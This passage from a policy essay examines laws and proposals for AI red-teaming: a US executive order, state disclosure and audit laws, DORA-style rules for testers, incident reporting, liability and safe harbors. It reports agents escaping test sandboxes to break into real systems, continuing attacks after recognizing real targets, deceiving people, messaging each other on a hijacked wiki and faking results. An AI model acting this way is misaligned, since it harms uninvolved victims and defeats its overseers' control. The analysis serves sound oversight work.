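President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary program for models with advanced hacking skills. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes how it works. Federal agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, starting with "trusted partners" chosen in collaboration with the government.

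Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days the European Code suggests for most evaluations. But the American program tests only hacking skill, so the owner of the invoice assistant would learn nothing about false bills from a good result.

The order expressly rules out any mandatory license or approval for new models, and companies face no penalty for staying out. Levi and colleagues still expect companies to feel pressure to take part, because those that decline may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status.

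The White House finished the framework for these tests in August but did not publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. The companies reportedly asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares versions of a model during development, and the White House agreed. The framework also reportedly excludes open models. This is a serious omission if they become nearly as good at hacking as closed models, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

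Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask for a public framework. They wanted to know which agencies decide whether a model is a national security risk, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could lead customers to choose Chinese ones.

In August 2024, the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are also voluntary, as is the British institute's testing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced models to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy.

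### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

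SB 53 doesn't require red-teaming or any other particular test. It relies on public disclosure and a ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that tests poorly can comply if it describes its tests honestly. The law also clearly covers developers' internal use of their models, a subject in dispute in Europe. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use.

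The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Those records would have been more useful to an auditor than a published summary. The state later amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

Both states decide whom to regulate based mainly on the developer, which Gardhouse and colleagues see as an advantage because it is easier to know who has to comply. The AI Act's strictest duties depend instead on the features or intended use of a model or system, which are hard to settle in advance for an agent that can do many jobs. However, under the state laws, a small company with a highly capable agent may escape the main duties.

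### Should testing be compulsory?

One argument for a legal duty is that competition could lead AI companies to release products without enough testing, as Virkkunen warned. A company that tests for an extra month bears the cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been harmed, including some who never used its product. Voluntary access is also uneven, since OpenAI offered the Commission a model and Anthropic did not.

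Critics can reply that companies will treat a compulsory test as a formality. The Code makes this possible by letting them choose methods they consider "appropriate" or "state of the art" and then justify the choice. A company could hire qualified people for 20 business days and still give them easy tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this discretion opens the Code to different interpretations and makes it harder to enforce.

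The reporting rules make it riskier for a company to run an easy test. The AI Office receives the methods, the scores and some of the transcripts, and can repeat an evaluation. An expert who reads this material could recognize an easy test. This check therefore depends on whether the office has enough experts to read the reports, which is the main doubt about its staffing.

A more detailed law would reduce companies' discretion but would soon be out of date. A law that prescribed the ready-made attacks in CAISI's experiment, for instance, would have missed the tailored one that succeeded far more often. Developers could also train their models to pass a fixed test. A better law would set the conditions of the test and let the attackers choose their methods. It could require that attackers get a minimum amount of time and number of tries, and that they know how the defenses work. The Code's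 provisions on time and access already do part of this.

Small developers may find even a flexible duty expensive. In Europe, the threshold for systemic risk exempts most of them, and smaller companies above it can write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help. Campus Technology considers the American program a greater danger to small developers, even though it is voluntary. Large companies have security teams and government contacts, while a small one may not know when the framework applies or how to prepare for a classified evaluation. If federal agencies start to expect their suppliers to participate, the program could become a requirement without the procedural protections of formal regulation.

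Secrecy makes that problem worse. Customers will not know which tests a model took, what counted as a pass or how it compares with others, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies equally. The government has good reason to hide the tasks, since a detailed hacking benchmark could help criminals improve their own systems. But officials could still publish who makes the decisions, what kinds of skill they test and how a developer can appeal, and put the rest in a classified annex, as the senators suggested for the administration's answer to their letter.

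A duty to test can also create danger. The Code calls for tests of hacking skill, sometimes with the version of a model that has the fewest safeguards, and the break-ins of 2026 happened mostly in tests of this kind. The Code does require isolated environments around models, but to prevent sabotage and theft of the model's parameters, not to protect strangers whose systems an agent might attack. A government that makes such tests compulsory should therefore also regulate how companies run them.

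## Rules for those who run the tests

The laws that call for adversarial testing of AI contain few rules on how testers must behave during a test. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already sets such rules for finance. It makes large financial firms hire hackers to attack them, and it regulates the hackers as well as the firms.

### A precedent from banking

DORA requires "threat-led penetration testing", in which testers imitate the criminals most likely to attack a particular firm. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires selected firms to run such a test at least every three years, though an authority can change the frequency. The testers attack the live systems the firm depends on, so a mistake could interrupt payments or corrupt customers' data.

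*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They apply to the most important banks, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, and other large firms such as leading stock exchanges.

Both the firm and the financial authority must approve a test. The firm lists its critical functions, the computer systems that support them and its proposed targets in a document that its board and the authority must approve. The testers then write a plan that names the techniques they may and may not use, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. The authority and the firm's "control team", a small group of employees who manage the test and keep it secret from their colleagues, both approve the plan. Any later change to the targets also needs approval.

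An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. It must provide five references and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The firm being tested can depart from these requirements in exceptional circumstances if it reduces the added risk and records how. With permission, a firm can use its own staff as testers, but it has to hire outsiders for every third test. The largest banks must always use outsiders.

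Before the attack, the control team assesses what could go wrong, including harm to other companies. The testers may not add systems to the scope without permission, damage equipment or deliberately interrupt a critical function. The rules also call for "scope and date kill switches", which disable attack tools outside the agreed targets or after the agreed date. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report every week. The leader of the control team can suspend the test if it endangers data or services. Afterwards, the testers remove any back doors they installed and delete the passwords they stole.

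The testers' report is due within four weeks. The defenders, who learn only at the end that the attack was a test, write their own account within ten weeks, and the two teams replay the attack together. The firm then sends the authority a summary and a repair plan that lists the cause of each weakness and who will fix it. In return, the authority attests that the test followed the rules, but it doesn't certify that the firm is secure.

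### What carries over to agents

Much of this would suit a subversion test, in which testers attack an agent with its owner's consent. If a bank used an AI agent to approve payments, a team working under DORA could already attack the agent along with the staff and software around it. A capability test, in which the agent does the attacking, differs from a bank test in three ways.

The first is consent. A bank agrees to an attack on its own systems, and an authority approves it. Hugging Face did not agree to the intrusion, and no approval from OpenAI or a regulator could have made it acceptable. Rules for capability tests are therefore meant mainly to protect strangers, while DORA mainly protects the firm under test, its customers and the financial system.

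Agents also can't be held to a test's scope the way people can, because they have nothing comparable to the career a human tester may lose for breaking into the wrong company. In 2026, several agents kept attacking after recognizing that their targets were real. The rules therefore have to place personal duties on the people who start and supervise the run.

The third difference is speed and scale. Weekly reports would have been too slow in July, when OpenAI's agents began and ended their intrusion within three days. An authority approves each bank's test separately, every three years, but it could not do that for a developer with 141,006 runs to review. It could instead approve a type of test and its environment, then require a new approval if the developer changes the network connection, the safeguards or the kind of target.

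### Rules for the run itself

A written scope for an agent should list actions as well as systems. A DORA test plan has to set limits on deceiving staff, but the UK AI Security Institute didn't forbid agents to deceive people in its July test. The scope should also state what the agent should do if its target is missing or its task is impossible.

Instructions alone are too weak, so a second rule would require someone to check the isolation before each test. DORA offers no model for this because its tests take place on live systems. Anthropic and its contractor Irregular each misunderstood what the other had set up, and a contract promising isolation might not have exposed the mistake. A better rule would require one named person to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and sign a record of the result. If the agent needs the internet, the tester could list the addresses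 it may contact and block the rest.

Isolation can fail, as OpenAI's did, so a third rule would require live monitoring, both by software that can block an agent immediately and by a person on call at all hours. Monitoring should cover network traffic as well as the agent's reasoning, because the reasoning can be misleading.

Someone must also have the power, and preferably the duty, to stop a run. A rule could require every developer to pause after a severe alert, which is OpenAI's new policy, and to let someone outside the research team decide whether to continue. False alarms need not be very disruptive. If a monitor wrongly stopped one run in a thousand, a developer with 141,006 runs would have to restart about 141 of them.

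Finally, a rule could copy DORA's duty to clean up. Some agents in the British test found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. If testers had to close such accounts and delete stolen credentials after every run, later agents would be less likely to benefit from earlier misconduct.

### Contractors

A developer that hires an evaluator may lose track of who is responsible for what. Under DORA, a financial firm that includes a supplier in its test keeps full responsibility for complying with the law. Firms that jointly test a shared supplier also remain fully responsible for the test's impact. An equivalent rule for AI tests would keep the developer responsible for its model even when a contractor runs the environment.

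DORA also lets European regulators designate a technology supplier as critical if many financial firms rely on it and could not easily replace it. They can then demand documents from the supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. Irregular's faulty environments affected Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, so there is a case for supervising such an evaluator directly instead of relying on four customers to find the same fault separately. But few organizations can do this work, and the cost of heavy supervision might drive out the smaller ones.

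### Telling the victims

An organization that an agent has broken into needs to know quickly, because it may have to replace passwords, check for altered files and warn its customers. European privacy law generally requires an organization to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning about it, but an organization can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Two of the companies that Claude broke into had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them.

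DORA lists "potential breach notification" among the testers' tasks after an attack. A rule for AI tests could be stricter and require the developer to give notice within a day of discovering an intrusion, even if it knows little more than the time of the intrusion, the addresses its agent used and the credentials the agent obtained. The developer could explain the cause later. Some early warnings will be false alarms, but changing passwords unnecessarily does far less damage than several more weeks of exposure.

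### Europe's duty to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The deadlines in days come from the voluntary Code of Practice, although Fortune (2026) attributes them to Article 55. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report covers the timeline, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*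 puts the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach at five days after the company becomes aware of it.

These rules were tested in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents infiltrated RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days from May 12 and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

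A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report, adding that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Soares says the Act required a report, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A four-day halt to registrations at a code library doesn't obviously fit any of these. It fits better under cybersecurity breaches, a category in the Code, which OpenAI has signed.

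By contrast, OpenAI did file a report about a German-language wiki, where the harm is harder to identify. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how agents occupied the dormant site for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used it to message one another. The Commission would not disclose when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly. OpenAI has argued that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting misaligned behavior. The Next Web accepts this for cases like the wiki, which involve neither a security breach nor measurable harm.

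Companies can also inform officials without a formal report. According to EU officials quoted in the Financial Express, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before the public learned of them. A private briefing may help a regulator respond, but it may not provide the timeline, root cause and follow-up that the Code requires.

The dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models extends to this duty. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians consider the Hugging Face intrusion reportable. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, argues that it isn't, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory. It is therefore hard to say whether the exclusion applies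 to a test that was meant to be sealed but reached a real system. The Commission could settle much of the dispute by stating that an agent's intrusion into a real system is reportable whether or not the model is on the market.

### Three American deadlines

Three US states require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term in the same way. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares their reporting deadlines.

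| State law | In force | Ordinary deadline | If there is imminent risk of death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours |

In Illinois, the reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

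The definition of an incident matters more than the short deadlines. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion may not have been reportable under any of the three laws. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

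OpenAI's agents may have met the first part of that definition, though it is debatable whether getting around a restriction counts as deception. They probably met the second, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena find the last part hardest to satisfy. The intrusion injured nobody and cost little, so its connection to mass death or a billion dollars in damage is remote. A developer would have to investigate these questions before it knew whether it had to report, even though reports are meant to give officials the information they need to investigate.

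One proposal is a wider reporting duty that would cover unexpected behavior, signs of dangerous capability and security failures, even when nobody is harmed. It would also apply to models that the public can't use. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and the details after it has contained the problem, and it could combine less serious events in periodic reports. Officials could demand more information, such as how the test environment worked, which safeguards were off and whether the company had seen earlier signs of the problem.

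For tests, a simpler rule could require a developer to report whenever its agent enters, or tries to enter, a system outside the written scope. Testers can check network logs for this without deciding whether the agent was deceptive. Some reports would concern trivial events, such as a wrong address in a setup file, and a regulator with a small staff might struggle to find the serious ones among them. Letting developers cover failed or harmless attempts in periodic reports would reduce that problem.

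A reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody notices the incident. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face's credentials among their agents' files on July 20, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21. Counting from July 20, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by July 23 and a 15-day rule by August 4. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a 72-hour rule would not have shortened that period. Such a rule even gives careless developers an advantage, since a company that never reads its transcripts has little to report. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require monitoring.

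### Who is liable

Laws against hacking assume that a person decides to break in. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies only if the intruder knows the access is unauthorized. If a company's staff believed its agent was attacking a dummy network, a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent or knowledge. The agent is not a legal person, so what it wrote about its intentions doesn't establish what the company intended.

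The company's legal position weakens if its staff see that an agent is inside a stranger's system and let the run continue, because a prosecutor could then argue that the access has become intentional. Clear records of alerts and decisions help both companies that stopped the run promptly and victims of companies that didn't.

Victims can sue under the American statute in some circumstances, but it bars claims for the negligent design of software. Many would have to rely on ordinary negligence law instead, and show that the tester owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused their loss. The accidents of 2026 make it easier for future victims to prove that precautions were inadequate, because a tester can no longer credibly call such an escape unforeseeable. If most developers adopt live monitoring and checks on isolation, a court may also treat these as the minimum.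 However, US courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a company that spent a week investigating an intrusion but suffered no physical damage might recover little.

The new European product liability directive offers companies in that position even less, because it compensates individuals and does not cover the business losses of a company such as Hugging Face. Gianmarco Gori, the legal scholar who doubts how far the AI Act reaches unreleased models, told Soares that a manufacturer can also argue that the product left the company's control against its will. He asked whether an AI company should only have to show that it didn't want the accident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

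US state officials have turned to consumer and privacy law. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3 that it might have violated these laws, and asked it to keep all records of the Hugging Face incident. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 20, and California's issued one on September 30 as part of a broader investigation. A subpoena is an investigative step and doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

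A contract between a developer and an evaluator can specify who checks the connection, who watches the run, who calls the victim, what insurance each side carries and which of them finally pays for a loss. It can't remove the rights of a victim who never signed it. If an evaluator accidentally connects the invoice assistant to a real bank during a test, and the assistant sends out a stranger's money, the stranger could still make a claim against the developer or the evaluator. The contract would determine only whether one could recover the cost from the other. A small evaluator may be unable to cover such a loss, which is a good reason to copy DORA's insurance requirement.

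### Keeping findings from a court

The risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep test results secret. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, and companies sometimes hope it will cover a red team's report.

TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports on a discussion of legal privilege for test records at the RSAC 2026 security conference. Kip Boyle, a security consultant, warned that opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain the records, and that copying a lawyer on an email isn't enough to protect them. David Patariu, an attorney, said a company can't run a test and claim privilege afterwards, because this looks like an attempt to hide the documents. He advised involving lawyers before the test begins.

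The most legally dangerous document for an AI agent's owner is a finding that nobody acted on. If a report warns that the invoice assistant will pay any account named in a bill, and the owner doesn't fix it, a supplier who later loses money has proof that the owner knew. The panelists still thought it would be a mistake to avoid creating such proof by not testing. Regulators and courts increasingly expect adversarial testing, and a company that can show its tests and repairs is in a better position than one that can't.

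When a company uses legal privilege to keep a report confidential and protect itself in court, the victim, other developers and auditors can't learn from the report. Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a law could require companies to report what an agent did, when it did it and which systems it reached, while leaving the lawyers' assessment of liability confidential. Testers can make this reporting easier by keeping transcripts and logs separate from legal advice from the start.

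### Outsiders who test without an invitation

All these rules concern testers who work for a developer or with its agreement. Independent researchers also find flaws in AI products, but the developer may treat them as attackers. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. A company can close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit or prosecution.

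US anti-hacking law threatens testers less than it once did. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't "exceed authorized access" merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind private companies and may not cover tests for bias. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on bias and other harms in generative AI from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from platforms' control over access rather than from the ban.

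*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow a company's rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would make a legal commitment not to sue these researchers and a technical commitment to protect them from losing their accounts. Because a company has an interest in excluding its critics, the paper suggests that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, or that companies could at least offer a fair way to appeal suspensions.

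Companies have since offered narrower versions. In 2024, Anthropic began paying invited researchers up to $15,000 for a method that reliably defeats its safeguards across many subjects. OpenAI started a similar program in 2025 for biological risks, with a top prize of $25,000. In both programs, the company chooses the subject and the participants. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice go further by promising not to punish certain outside evaluators for testing or publishing. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programs for other companies, published a standard promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized. Any company can adopt the promise, but it covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

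That last limit is especially important for agents. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the invoice assistant obeys instructions hidden on a web page. The assistant's maker can authorize the whole test if the researcher plants the text on their own page and uses a test account, but its permission doesn't cover the damage if the researcher uses a stranger's website or the assistant sends real money to a real supplier. A safe harbor for agent research must require researchers to use accounts, pages and data they control, or to get separate consent from anyone else whose systems the agent could reach.

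### Could attackers claim the same protection?

The obvious objection to a safe harbor is that a criminal caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher. Both may type the same prompts, so a company that sees someone ask for a computer virus can't tell why they want it, and waiting to find out may help a criminal.

The legal part of the proposal largely withstands this objection because a court or company applies it afterwards, when there is more evidence. A researcher can show a plan, a test account and a record of promptly reporting to the developer. A criminal who used the answer to rob someone has broken the conditions, even if they call the attack "research". The promise also doesn't require the company to switch off its filters.

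The objection is stronger against guaranteed access, which the company has to grant before it knows what the person will do. Checking applicants in advance reduces the danger but makes the system slower and favors researchers with well-known employers. A sensible compromise would set stricter requirements for riskier tests. Anyone who follows the rules could test whether an agent leaks invented customer data. A researcher who wants to remove the safeguards from a model with strong hacking skills would need prior approval and an isolated environment. The developer's own testers should meet similar requirements.

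### Permits for tests that would otherwise be crimes

For some subjects, a company's promise cannot protect testers because the test itself may break the criminal law. In Britain, it is an offense to make or possess sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. A tester who checks whether a model can produce such images could commit this offense if the model generates one.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to solve this problem. It would let ministers authorize testers such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images online. These testers could then examine a model's safeguards before release. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government planned to have experts design safeguards against leaks and ways to support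 the staff who do the testing. The Internet Watch Foundation counted 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

Unlike a safe harbor, a permit requires an authority to name the tester beforehand. Permits suit cases where even a successful, careful test creates something dangerous or illegal. The authority can also set conditions and withdraw the permit if the tester breaks them. However, unknown researchers, who often find what established testers miss, are unlikely to get a permit.

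Lawmakers could use the same model for the most dangerous hacking tests. A permit could specify the test environment, the maximum level of risk and the people in charge, and a breach could suspend it until the holder explains the cause. Unlike the British scheme, the permit would not need to excuse a crime, since attacking one's own dummy network is legal. Nor should it excuse an intrusion into another company's network, because no authority can consent on that company's behalf.

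### Telling the people who can fix it

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard report forms, rules of conduct for researchers, and disclosure programs that accept more than security bugs. It also proposes a shared center that would pass reports to every company affected, because many attacks that work on one model also work on others.

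Agents make the last proposal more useful. If a hidden instruction in a bill takes over the invoice assistant, the fault may lie with the model, the software that gives it tools, the mail service or the firm that let it pay without approval. A researcher usually can't tell which, and each company may refer the report to another. A shared center could send the same evidence to all of them and record who has responded.

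Publishing a flaw immediately would help criminals before anyone has fixed it, but a company that can delay publication forever has little reason to fix it. Security researchers usually give the company a fixed period before they publish. The Code of Practice similarly limits the delay to 30 business days for the evaluators it protects. That may be too short if the fix requires retraining a model, and too long if criminals already use the flaw. If they do, the researcher could tell users at once to turn off the affected feature, and hold back the working attack until the company has fixed the flaw.

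## Independent auditors and their access

An outside evaluator can check a developer's claims that it tested a model properly and followed its own safety rules. The developer or a regulator appoints the evaluator, and the two sides agree on the questions, the period under review and what the evaluator may see. The evaluator then examines the model, the records or the company. The developer usually reads a draft of the report and removes secrets before publication. A restriction at any of these stages can leave the public with a reassuring report backed by little evidence.

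### Three jobs that people call auditing

An outside evaluator may do any of three jobs, which answer different questions:

- **Testing the model.** The evaluator attacks the model or gives it tasks, as the British and American institutes do. The result is evidence about the model itself.
- **Checking the developer's tests.** The evaluator reads the developer's evidence and judges whether it supports the developer's conclusions. METR (2026) did this for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI models automating research. METR published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report.
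- **Checking compliance.** The evaluator compares what the company did with what its safety policy promised.

Suppose a developer's policy promises that outsiders will attack every new model for 20 days before release. A compliance auditor could check contracts and dates to confirm that this happened. A reviewer of the tests would ask whether the attacks were hard enough to support the claim that the model is safe, and a tester would attack the model. If the policy doesn't mention fraud, the developer could pass the compliance audit even if an invoice assistant built on its model pays every false bill.

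### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, it is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It applies to companies above the computing and revenue thresholds used in California's SB 53. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

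Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on safety frameworks. That section requires the framework to explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using its models internally. It also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would check whether the developer followed its own incident procedures, but not necessarily whether it met the state's reporting deadline.

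The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The Act doesn't mention test transcripts or access to the model. An auditor could make a good case for seeing transcripts if the developer made promises about testing in its framework, but would find it harder to justify running new tests. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and keep information confidential, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

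The auditor needs experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It also lists the auditor's staff, their conflicts of interest and the information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

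The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. However, the bill as passed by the Senate exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. Still, officials would have trouble noticing if a company labeled an embarrassing finding a trade secret. The auditor would know, but might have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the Act's whistleblower protections apply to developers' own safety staff.

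A developer that doesn't hire an auditor, or breaks its own framework, faces the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. The maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3 percent. For larger companies, a published finding that they broke their own safety policy may be a greater deterrent than the fine.

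### Optional audits and compulsory registration in California

California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but doesn't require anyone to hire them. AB 1405 requires auditors to register.

| Law | Who it affects | What they do | Voluntary? | Date |
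|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Hire an auditor every year | No | From January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | AI auditors | Apply for designation | Yes | State criteria due by January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | AI developers | Hire a designated organization | Yes | No deadline |
| California SB 813 | Designated organizations | Report each year on their methods and on changes in funding | No | First report at least 12 months after designation |
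| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit | Register with the state | No | From January 2029 |

The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for designating organizations. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, methods and independence. Designated organizations can charge market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing these organizations, taking into account conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

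The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. The change removes a strong incentive to volunteer for certification, but it also protects victims if an auditor approves a dangerous model.

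AB 1405 will let members of the public report misconduct by registered auditors, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors can't take on a client if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final summary mentions only a much weaker ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

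SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the registry uses the same definition, an organization that only attacks models might not have to register. Many red-teamers could therefore go unregistered, although they produce much of the evidence that auditors will read.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

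No such federal requirement existed when DLA Piper reviewed the field in July 2026. Two members of Congress from different parties had released a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act", an early text circulated for comment. Under the draft, the federal government would license verification organizations, and large developers would have to hire them. Virginia has enacted a law, SB 384, that only directs officials to study whether such a system would work. If a federal audit requirement passes, Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of its own requirement, as long as the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent.

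### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access for people who test models. Each level specifies how testers can use the model and how much information they get about it.

At the lowest level of access, evaluators use the model much as a customer does and learn little about how it works. This is enough to prove a failure, such as the invoice assistant paying a false bill. But if the model doesn't complete a hacking task, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, refused the task or was blocked by a filter.

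The middle level gives evaluators deeper access and substantial information, which might include a version of the model without the usual filters, its private reasoning and the results of earlier tests. They can then better estimate what the model can do at its most dangerous, and notice if it writes in its reasoning that it is being tested.

At the highest level of access, evaluators have comprehensive information and can examine the model's parameters and internal calculations. They might retrain the model to draw out a hidden skill, or look for signs that it recognized a test even though its output didn't mention this. Methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect, so even full access may not give a definite answer.

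A compliance auditor needs contracts, internal messages and interviews with staff, and gains little from more access to the model. An incident investigator needs records of what happened and, ideally, access to the model involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

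### The risk of letting outsiders in

Every evaluator with access is another possible target for thieves. METR (2026) describes the theft of an API key, a password that lets software use a company's models. METR alerted the AI company concerned and had a security consultant check its findings. They found that the thief had taken nothing else. METR then tightened its rules about keeping credentials on outside devices, began reviewing applications that its researchers make public, and added alerts for unusual spending.

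The damage a thief could do grows with the level of access stolen. A company can cancel a stolen key within minutes, but until it does, a thief with a key to an unfiltered model could get help with hacking. The company has no way to disable a stolen copy of the model's parameters.

A developer can reduce the risk by having evaluators work in its offices and on its computers, but this gives the developer more control over the work. If evaluators can't copy a transcript or take full notes, they can't easily recheck a finding after they leave, and nobody else can repeat their analysis. Keeping the sensitive files on the developer's premises but letting evaluators return to them until publication would be safer for both sides.

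### Six days at OpenAI

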